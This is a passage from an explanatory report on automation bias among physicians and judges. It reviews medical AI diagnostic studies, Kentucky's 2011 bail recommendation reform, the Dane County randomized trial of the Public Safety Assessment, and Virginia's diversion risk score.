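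The physicians also gave too little weight to negative AI results. Huang and colleagues cite typical figures for the main dipstick measurement, which detects 81 percent of infections and correctly clears 58 percent of patients without one. If the probability of infection is 50 percent before testing, a positive result with that accuracy should raise it to 66 percent, and a negative one should lower it to 25 percent. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick. With the AI, they responded about correctly to a positive result but too little to a negative one, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

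Physicians who ignored the AI were much like the others in how they prescribed and practiced, though their clinics used less technology. They were more skeptical of the tool and more worried that they couldn't see how it worked. Because the dipstick was familiar and the AI tool was hypothetical, some of the 41 percent may be a reaction to novelty rather than to AI. It may also be a form of status quo bias. But doctors have some reason to treat the two tests differently when they have used one for years and have only a researcher's word that the other is accurate.

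A trial with a chatbot also points to under-use. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants had a median score of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians who had the model may have rejected good answers, but others may never have received them, because the answer depends on what the user types in.

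### Why the same profession makes both errors

A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The two are compatible, and Dratsch's radiologists relied on the advice both too much and too little within one set of mammograms. Some of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers design their experiments. Planting errors in the advice gives participants many chances to rely on it too much, while using a program that outperforms most participants leaves more room to rely on it too little.

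How much a radiologist should trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is. About 2 percent of people have a cerebral aneurysm, according to Kim and colleagues. Suppose a program finds 95 percent of aneurysms and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy scans. Out of 1,000 scans, it will flag 19 with an aneurysm and 98 without one, so a radiologist in a clinic soon learns that most alarms are false. In the Munich experiment by Kim and colleagues, the 20 scans contained 12 aneurysms. A radiologist used to the clinic's false alarms would seem to trust the program too little in such an experiment, and anyone who learned to trust the program there would trust it too much in the clinic. The same arithmetic applies when a risk assessment flags a defendant for violence in a place where arrests for violent offenses are rare.

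A doctor may also act on a warning without believing it. Two of the radiologists in Munich said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up on anything the program marked, even when they doubted it was an aneurysm. This legal pressure resembles the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. An extra scan ordered for this reason looks like automation bias in the data, but teaching the radiologist about probability would not prevent it.

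Confidence helps explain when each error occurs. Agarwal's radiologists did better with AI estimates when they were unsure, and worse when they were already confident that nothing was wrong. Experienced radiologists are sure more often, which may protect them against false alarms but also makes a correct warning less likely to change their reading.

The form of the advice probably also matters. Dratsch's radiologists saw a category they could copy, while Agarwal's saw a probability they had to combine with their own. Nobody seems to have tested both displays on the same images, so this is a guess, but it fits the finding that wrong advice hurt pilots' performance more when the aid recommended an action.

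The order in which people see the advice and form their own opinion has a better-documented effect. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own opinion. Both physicians and lay people did this, and physicians deferred particularly strongly when they began with a language model's explanation. Kim and colleagues had told their radiologists to look at the program's marks first, which may have made the false alarms more persuasive. In many American courts, the risk score is already in the file when the judge opens it.

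### Explanations, workload and warnings

Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. Working with the AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI on their own, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. One would expect the worse results if people cannot reliably tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, since they will overrule some of the right ones.

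*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is difficult to check. It cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI support made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without any. A judge can easily look up a cited precedent, but it is close to impossible to check in a single case whether a defendant really has a 30 percent chance of missing court.

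The same review concludes that explanations, which should make AI advice easier to check, do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested this with real admission records of patients with rare blood diseases. After seeing a misleading response from a language model, physicians usually kept their first answer or gave a worse one, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The experiment is less informative than it sounds, because a physician who kept the same answer may have been right to disregard the model. The confidence interval for the effect is also very wide, with odds ratios from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

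AI advice can also change how confident people are without changing what they decide. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, one reason trainee radiologists gave for changing a rating after seeing AI output was that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A count of changed ratings would miss this effect, but a more confident doctor may be slower to order another test.

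There is less evidence on workload in medicine than in aviation, where workload is central to the attention model. MedPath's record of the trial in Pakistan lists time pressure and fatigue among the conditions that can make automation bias worse. But every physician in that trial had the same 75 minutes, so the trial could not test the effect of either. In Munich, radiologists at all levels of experience read scans faster with the program. Some said it encouraged complacency, and many were not very worried about aneurysms it might miss, because they assumed its makers had designed it to miss very few. That attitude can lead to omission errors. The experiment was poorly suited to detect them, because the researchers had chosen scans on which the program made false alarms.

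Specific warnings have worked better than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, yellow or green light. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

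The light changed from case to case, unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment. But the researchers based the ratings on three different language models, so the light was also a second opinion. Physicians may have checked the evidence more carefully when they saw a warning, or they may just have followed the light. If they just followed it, any mistake that all three models missed would still mislead them.

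## Kentucky: bail decisions with and without a recommendation

In the flight experiment on icing, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action as well as showing where the ice was. Kentucky made a similar change in 2011, when a new law added a recommendation for most defendants to the risk level that judges could already hear. The reform is better evidence of whether a recommendation changes judges' decisions than of whether it improves them.

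### The 2011 reform

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who worked for the courts, interviewed the defendant and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge decided in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant and before any prosecutor had reviewed the charge. The main choice was whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant had to post to leave jail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who couldn't raise the money couldn't pay a company to post it for them.

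The officers calculated risk with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the level, so a defendant with 6 points and one with 13 sounded equally risky.

The new law took effect on June 8, 2011, as part of an effort to cut the number of people in jail. According to the text in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant on their own recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing unless the defendant breaks its terms. A later version of the statute, published by FindLaw, requires the same for moderate-risk defendants, but judges must also consider GPS monitoring. Release without money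 bail therefore became the presumptive decision for both groups. The law included no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Judges could still require money bail by giving the pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk." The law also required them to consider the risk level, which had been an optional part of the call.

The presumption went against most judges' usual practice. About 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, but before the reform judges released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. If judges had a status quo bias, it would have made them less likely to follow the new recommendation.

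### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

When a court introduces a score and a recommendation together, researchers can't easily tell which of them changed the judges' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Albright (2025), gets around this problem by studying about 131,000 first bail decisions made in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. The scoring formula stayed the same throughout, but partway through, a law introduced recommendations for some scores and not others. The law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so the study leaves those offenses out.

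Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones. A general change in judges' attitudes should have affected both groups, but only the first group received the recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the first group than in the second, an increase of about half over the first group's starting rate of 31 percent. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13.

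Albright then looked at marginal cases, those close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points differ little from those with 14, but after June 2011 only the former came with a recommendation. They had some advantage even without it, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and fewer of them had a felony conviction. Albright therefore measured the jump in lenient decisions at the cutoff before and after the reform, and did the same at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides:

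| Cutoff | Jump before the reform | Jump after the reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If nothing else changed at the cutoff, the recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 6.2 percentage points (first row). That share was 16 percent just above the cutoff, so this is an increase of about 40 percent.

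But part of the 6.2 points could be due to the word "moderate" if some judges had not been hearing the risk level before the reform. Albright used the second row to estimate how large that part might be. Only the label differs at the lower cutoff, so if every judge had already been hearing the level, the jump there should have been as large before the reform as after it. The earlier jump was 80 percent as large, which suggests that judges had been using the level in about 80 percent of cases.

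If so, when a judge heard "moderate" instead of "high", the defendant's chances improved by at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). The reform introduced the label in the remaining fifth of cases, so the label can explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

This range is less precise than it looks, because it treats every figure in the table as exact. The pre-reform figures come from less than three months of cases, and the 2.0-point difference is not statistically significant. The headline estimate of the increase for marginal cases has also fallen, from the 50 percent Albright gave in March 2024 to 40 percent. Even a 40 percent increase is small in absolute terms, because the recommendation changed about six in every hundred decisions near the cutoff. Most defendants near the cutoff still had to post money.

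A simpler test supports the main result. About 7 percent of cases were misdemeanors in which the defendant had a score of zero. A judge who already knows that a defendant has no record and faces a minor charge learns almost nothing more from the label "low risk." But the rate of release without money bail also rose for these defendants, by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent.

### Why judges followed the recommendation

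The computer's prediction had not changed, so trust in it cannot by itself explain these results. Judges could still have deferred to the recommendation, but we can't tell whether that led to errors, because Albright measured bail decisions and not whether the additional people released missed court or committed crimes. Requiring money bail from someone with no record and a minor charge may well have been the mistake.

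Sentencing guidelines provide better evidence that judges follow wrong recommendations. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used cases in which somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The wrong recommendations, whether too high or too low, still affected the sentences judges imposed. But people had made these calculations, so the study is weak evidence about trust in computers.

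The effort of departing from the presumption seems unlikely to explain much of why judges stayed with it, since they only had to say a few words to someone already on the phone. But defaults can also work by looking like a recommendation from whoever set them, according to the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, and the Kentucky presumption was in fact a recommendation.

Under the presumption, a judge still had to decide every case, but Kentucky has since introduced something closer to a true default. Pretrial specialists can now release some low- to moderate-risk people without contacting a judge, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*.

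Albright's explanation is that the recommendation partly shields judges from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone needlessly. Albright told the Minneapolis Fed's magazine that after the reform, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

Albright's model shows how this could change a decision. Suppose half the people who receive money bail stay in jail because they can't pay, and a judge considers the blame for a bad release five times as bad as jailing someone. The model assumes the judge takes no blame if a person who did pay gets into trouble. The judge will then require money bail whenever the risk of trouble is above 10 percent (0.5 ÷ 5). If the recommendation moves half the blame to the legislature, the cutoff rises to 20 percent. A defendant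 with a 15 percent risk is now released without money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

Here the judge is penalized less for a mistaken release if the advice was to release, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess add a penalty for ignoring advice to detain.

The Kentucky results fit this explanation, but Albright tests it against just one alternative, that a recommendation matters only because it tells judges the risk level. Another possibility is that the law changed judges' predictions. Judges knew that moderate-risk defendants were riskier than low-risk ones, but not how likely either group was to cause trouble, so they may have taken the law as a sign that "moderate" meant safe enough to release. But this can hardly explain the result for people with a score of zero.

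Judges may also have released more people because the law told them to. Following a statute is part of a judge's job, so judges could do it without bias or fear of blame. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York often said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright takes this as a sign that they were using the law as cover from blame, but some may have just been describing the law. The Kentucky data can't be used to tell whether judges were following the law or using it as cover, because the recommendation came from the legislature in every case.

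If judges use recommendations as cover against blame, they should follow them more closely when they have more to fear from voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterward, and there was little change in how often defendants got into trouble. This fits the idea that blame matters, but judges who fear voters might become harsher toward high-risk defendants even without an algorithm's advice.

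### Release rates and old habits

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) give a less encouraging account of the same reform. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen to 100 percent if judges had always followed the presumption. Within a couple of years, the actual share had fallen below 63 percent.

The four-point rise is much smaller than Albright's 15 because the studies count different things. Albright counts decisions not to require money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac count everyone who left jail, including those who paid. Many people who no longer had to post money would probably have paid it and been released anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That is a fair description of the change in Kentucky's releases, but less so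 of the change in its bail decisions.

The decision still matters a great deal to people who can't pay. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Fayette County arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, and White spent 83 days in jail before trial.

The later fall in releases is hard to explain by protection or effort alone, because the law offered judges the same protection in 2013 as in 2011, and overriding it took the same few words. The fall fits better with judges complying while the reform was new and then returning to their old habit of requiring money. However, Stevenson and Doleac's figures follow one group over time without a comparison group, so something else may have reduced releases. Albright's main estimates don't settle this, because they average the two years after the reform.

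Judges also differed widely. Some released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others almost none. The median judge released 37 percent this way, overriding the presumption in nearly two-thirds of cases. Some of this variation may reflect differences in their defendants, but it is hard to explain if most judges followed the recommendation automatically.

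Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that risk scores could give judges political cover for leniency, but only when they already want to be lenient. That would help explain why some judges used the presumption so little. A judge who thinks most defendants should post money does not need protection from blame for releasing them.

Stevenson and Doleac argue that much of the resistance arises because voters or legislators decide whether most state judges keep their jobs. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the jail population fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Governors appoint New Jersey's judges, and two successive governors had championed criminal justice reform. But New Jersey made many changes besides adopting a risk tool, and comparing two states can't show how much the method of choosing judges mattered.

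The recommendation may also have helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The 2025 version does not include this analysis.

Such a gap can arise in two ways. Individual judges may follow the recommendation less often when the defendant is Black (selective adherence), or Black defendants may more often come before judges who rarely follow it for anyone. Suppose one judge follows the presumption in 70 percent of cases and another in 10 percent, and each treats Black and white defendants alike. Both hear the same number of cases, but 80 percent of the first judge's defendants are white and 80 percent of the second's are Black. Then 58 percent of white defendants will benefit from the presumption,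 compared with 22 percent of Black defendants. Training individual judges to treat defendants equally would not close that gap, because both already do.

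## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomized trial of a pretrial risk score

Kentucky introduced its recommendations everywhere at once, so Albright had to estimate what judges would have decided without them. In Dane County, a trial randomly selected which cases came with a risk score. A test of automation bias needs decisions made with the advice, decisions made without it, and the correct answers. The trial provides both sets of decisions. The correct answers are partly missing, but the researchers found a way to compare error rates anyway.

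### The score and the hearing

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor instrument from the first section. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, explain that the foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development and wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the United States without an interview. Age is the only personal characteristic among the nine factors, so the PSA does not use race or gender.

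The developers seem to have set the points by fitting a standard statistical model to past cases and rounding the results, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They also cite a review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a measure called AUC, where a coin flip would score 0.5. An AUC of 0.64 means that if you pick at random one defendant who gets into trouble and one who doesn't, the instrument gives the first a higher score 64 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

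Dane County's matrix turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond or one of three levels of cash bail. The researchers combined the three cash bail levels into one category. A signature bond, like Kentucky's unsecured bond, costs the defendant nothing unless they break its terms. Wisconsin, like Kentucky, has no commercial bail bonds.

The hearing usually lasts three to seven minutes. Unlike the Kentucky judges on the phone, the official in Dane County sees the defendant, hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer, and has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official and both lawyers also received a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the record they were based on, but only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so nobody could choose which group a case went into.

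*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 of these cases, about 40 percent of the total, using only each person's first arrest in the study period.

### One main decision-maker

Commissioners hold these hearings, though most of the studies call them judges. Greiner and colleagues report that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted "the overwhelming majority" of them. A photograph in Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* shows another commissioner, Brian Asmus, deciding the case of Eddie Armstrong on May 25, 2018. Armstrong had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date, but the PSA recommended a signature bond. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Asmus called it a close call and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

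The trial has many cases but very few decision-makers. Its confidence intervals account for chance differences between defendants but not for differences between judges, which were large in Kentucky. Another commissioner might have followed none of the recommendations or nearly all of them.

When Hanson read the printout, he looked first at the score for missing court, then at recent missed dates, pending cases and the score for new arrests. He paid less attention to the recommendation, because he suspected it came more from a debate about community standards than from evidence. Yet the published analyses measure how often decisions matched that recommendation. The recommendation did have some influence in court. Staff said the commissioner would ask prosecutors who wanted something different to explain why.

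### What the defendant would have done

The selective labels problem from the first section applies here to every defendant given cash bail, because nobody can observe what that defendant would have done with a signature bond. This includes defendants who pay and leave jail, since the money at stake might change how they behave.

Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by this partly unobserved behavior. A signature bond is correct if the defendant would have no new arrest with one, and cash bail is correct if the defendant would. There are two ways to be wrong:

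- A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then has a new arrest.
- A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest with a signature bond.

The researchers measure false negatives and false positives each as a share of all cases, so the two shares add up to the misclassification rate. They can observe only the false negatives.

Randomization largely overcomes this problem. Because the two groups differ only by chance, about the same share of people in each would have avoided a new arrest if released on a signature bond. The judge gave each of these people either a signature bond, the correct decision, or cash bail, a false positive. So if the judge gives correct signature bonds to more people after seeing the PSA, false positives must fall by the same amount.

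The counts in Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the first article on the trial, show how this works. There were 943 cases without the PSA and 948 with it:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 22.4% (211) | 21.3% (202) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (correct) | 52.4% (494) | 53.1% (503) | +0.7 |
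| Cash bail, needless (false positive) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |
| Misclassification rate | unknown | unknown | −1.7 |

If 70 percent of defendants would have avoided a new arrest with a signature bond, the false positives were 17.6 percent of cases without the PSA and 16.9 percent with it. If the true share was 65 percent, they were 12.6 and 11.9 percent. The difference is 0.7 points either way, so the researchers can estimate it without knowing the true share. (The last row differs slightly from the sum of the figures above it because of rounding. The researchers later made small corrections to the data, and their own estimates also adjust for the defendants' characteristics.)

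The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only by changing the bail decision. This is doubtful because when a commissioner referred a defendant for supervision without specifying a level, the pretrial office used the level on the printout if there was one and its own judgment otherwise. The PSA could therefore have changed how closely the county supervised defendants, and perhaps how often police arrested them, even when bail stayed the same.

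New arrests are also an imperfect measure of these decisions. Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount needed to bring the defendant back to court, and commissioners thought mainly about whether the person would miss the next court date. When decisions are judged by new arrests, requiring cash from someone who would have skipped court but committed no crime counts as an error. In an earlier version of the article, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison for missed court dates and for violent crime, and found no significant improvement on either.

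### What changed when the judge saw the score

The 2024 version also gives the number of cases in which the judge agreed with the recommendation. This is how often the judge required cash bail:

| | PSA recommended a signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the PSA | 15% (89 of 599) | 43% (149 of 344) |
| Judge with the PSA | 11% (70 of 613) | 52% (173 of 335) |

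When the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30.1 percent of cases. When the judge saw the recommendation, the judge overrode it in 24.5 percent of cases. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The PSA made the judge a little harsher toward some defendants and a little more lenient toward others, and the two changes canceled out. The judge gave the same number of signature bonds, 705, in each group, so the total doesn't show the PSA's influence. The first article reported little overall effect on decisions. It also found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but only 400 of the defendants were women.

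Seeing the PSA did not significantly change the rate of false negatives, false positives or errors overall. Looking separately at cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail and those in which it recommended a signature bond, the researchers found no sign that the judge had become better at spotting wrong recommendations.

Hanson called the PSA the best tool he had and believed that it improved his decisions. When a researcher asked how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on arrests, missed court dates or time in jail, he said, "I'd be astonished." Students in the flight simulator also believed that their aid made them more accurate, and by their total scores they were right. Hanson had much less chance to find out whether he was right, because he never learned what most of the people he kept in jail would have done if released.

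A later trial in four Utah counties suggests that the shift toward the recommendation was not unique to Hanson. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases there, which judges decided from the files without a hearing. In 52.7 percent of all cases decided without the PSA, judges required cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release. With the PSA, the figure was 46.1 percent. The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge was more lenient, perhaps partly because the two places use different matrices.

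### The score without the judge

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers had to work out what would have happened if the county had followed every PSA recommendation. They only needed to consider the cases in which the judge and the PSA disagreed.

In the group without the PSA, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA would have recommended cash bail. The researchers know whether these defendants were arrested again. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent were. Following the PSA would then have corrected 78 false negatives and created 117 false positives. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the PSA would have recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows whether these defendants would have been arrested again if given a signature bond. Even if none would have been, following the PSA would have removed only 89 false positives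 while adding 117, a net increase of 28. If all would have been, the net increase would be 117.

So in this example the PSA certainly produces more false positives, but the total number of errors could be from 50 lower to 128 higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate limits like these from the real outcomes and narrow them by using both groups.

Their results follow a similar pattern. The PSA alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the judge, with no significant difference in false negatives. Its total error rate for new arrests was clearly higher than the judge's only among some defendants, notably those who were not white. In the 2024 version, its total error rate was also significantly higher when the researchers counted only violent crime. But only about 5 percent of defendants had a new violent arrest, so almost any system that requires cash bail more often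 will make more errors on that measure.

Which system is better also depends on how bad each error is. The researchers combine the errors in a single formula:

loss = share of false negatives + *w* × share of false positives

The weight *w* is the harm of an unnecessary bail requirement relative to the harm of a signature bond followed by a new arrest. The judge alone did better than the PSA alone when *w* was at least 1.78. The results are inconclusive below 1.78, which includes the view that a release followed by a new arrest is the worse mistake (*w* below 1). The PSA alone was not clearly better at any *w* from 0.01 to 100.

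This does not show that Hanson predicted behavior better than the PSA did. Dane County's matrix recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while Hanson required it in 25 percent when deciding without the PSA. A more lenient matrix would have produced fewer false positives from the same scores.

The researchers also used Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, to decide each case from the PSA's inputs. It also produced more false positives than the judge. Much stronger models now exist, and a model given the police account and the lawyers' arguments might produce different decisions.

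### What the null result leaves open

The trial is evidence against complete deference. The judge overrode almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, even though a high score is a warning and following it protects a judge from blame. But a judge who overrides many recommendations can still have some automation bias, if the advice the judge does follow is wrong.

If the PSA only ever moved the judge toward its recommendation, it changed about 5.6 percent of decisions. The error rate could then have risen by at most 5.6 points, if every change was a mistake, or fallen by at most 5.6, if every change was a correction. A simple calculation from the 2022 counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5, which covers almost all of that range. The published estimates adjust for defendants' records, which may narrow the interval somewhat, and Ben-Michael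 and colleagues call them relatively precise. They are precise enough to rule out a very large effect, but the PSA could not have had one anyway because it changed so few decisions.

The hypothetical judge in the first section improved by four points with a tool that corrected eight errors and caused four. A trial of this size would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting that improvement. It could also miss a small increase in errors. Even if the overall change were near zero, the tool could have corrected some errors and caused an equal number of new ones.

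In their final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) again found that decisions shifted modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58 percent when he did not. But 28 percent of all defendants in the PSA group had a new arrest, against 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

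Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low ones. Bail itself may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would get into trouble under one bail decision but not another.

If that is right, even excellent advice could have prevented only a few arrests. Suppose the PSA changes 5.6 percent of decisions and 5 percent of those defendants respond to bail. The PSA then affects the outcome in about three cases out of 1,000, far too few for this trial to detect. The unchanged arrest rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether the commissioner's judgment got better or worse.

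It also raises a problem with the definition of an error above, under which cash bail is correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if the same person would also be arrested again after posting bail. In that case, the defendant loses money or freedom and bail doesn't prevent an arrest. Imai and colleagues argue in their 2026 article that a good decision depends on what would happen under each option, and they separate people whom bail would keep from being arrested again from people for whom it would change nothing or make things worse. This requires a stronger assumption, that the researchers have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior. That is more plausible in Utah, where judges had only the files, which the researchers could also read, than in Dane County, where commissioners also heard the lawyers.

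### Advice in half the cases or in all of them

The comparison also assumes that whether one case came with a printout did not affect decisions in other cases. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They argue that researchers usually treat a judge's readiness to follow advice as fixed, when it may depend on the design of the experiment. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases may largely ignore it to treat defendants consistently, but might rely on it if it came with every case.

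Their simplest model is:

*J* = *b* + *a* × (share of earlier cases that came with advice)

*J* is the probability that the judge follows the advice when they would otherwise have decided differently, where *b* is the judge's basic readiness to follow it and *a* is how much exposure adds.

In Dane County, disagreement fell from 30.1 to 24.5 percent, as if the judge gave way in about 19 percent of the cases in which he would have disagreed. When every case has a printout, he will still give way in 19 percent of those cases if *a* is zero. At the other extreme, if *b* is zero, he will give way in 37 percent of them, and disagreement will fall to about 19 percent of all cases. The trial's results fit both possibilities equally well, because the share of cases with a printout stayed at about half throughout.

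Other mechanisms would make a trial overstate the effect of full use. A judge may be willing or able to act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, and will see about twice as many once every case has a score. A judge may also lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this last mechanism does not fit bail well, since judges often can't tell whether a score was wrong.

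They tested the three models in simulations based on the Dane County data, with invented judges who saw the PSA in different shares of their cases. In the exposure model, changing those shares altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results depend on the models' assumptions about how judges behave, and the simulations are not evidence that those assumptions are true.

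In their first article, Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case affected another and found none. Raji and Liu reply that such a test can detect whether the order of cases mattered, but not whether the overall share of cases with advice did. Hanson's account gives some reason to take the criticism seriously, though it suggests a different mechanism. He thought he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the PSA influenced both groups, and the trial understated its effect.

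A better design would give some judges the score in every case and others in none. That requires many judges, and Dane County had one who heard nearly all the cases. On January 3, 2020, the county began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Comparing Hanson's decisions before and after that date could have shown whether seeing the PSA in every case made him follow it more often, but the pandemic disrupted courts and jails within three months.

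## Virginia sentencing and big-city bail: when judges override

The Dane County trial could not show how judges differ in the advice they reject, because one commissioner heard nearly all the cases. Two larger studies can show this. The first covers felony sentencing across Virginia, where judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of prison or jail. The second compares 62 bail judges in a large city with the algorithm that advised them. It is better evidence on whether overrides help, because the law gives those judges only one goal.

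### A checkbox for diversion

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A new sentencing commission built a risk score to select them, and courts throughout the state began using it on July 1, 2002. Stevenson and Doleac studied the effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), and their 2019 working paper of the same title describes the procedure in detail.

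The score is for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, gender, employment, marital status, criminal record and a few other factors. If the total is below a cutoff, they check a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet, just under the guideline sentence. The alternative is usually probation, but for someone facing more than a year in prison it can also be a shorter term in jail.

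Virginia judges who depart from the sentencing guidelines must explain why in writing. But when the box recommending diversion is checked, both diversion and incarceration comply with the guidelines, so a judge can choose either without giving a reason. This made the recommendation weaker than Kentucky's presumption, which judges had to give a reason to override.

Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defense had already negotiated. Prosecutors were therefore partly responsible for some of the overrides in this study.

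### What the score changed

Judges followed 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion and diverted 16 percent of the people who had a score but no recommendation. Judges would probably have diverted more low-scoring people even without a recommendation, so to isolate its influence, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and just below the cutoff, much as Albright did in Kentucky. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

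To find the overall effect, the researchers compared how sentences changed after July 2002 for offenders who were eligible for the score and for those who were not. These are the estimates from the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the final article, with confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors:

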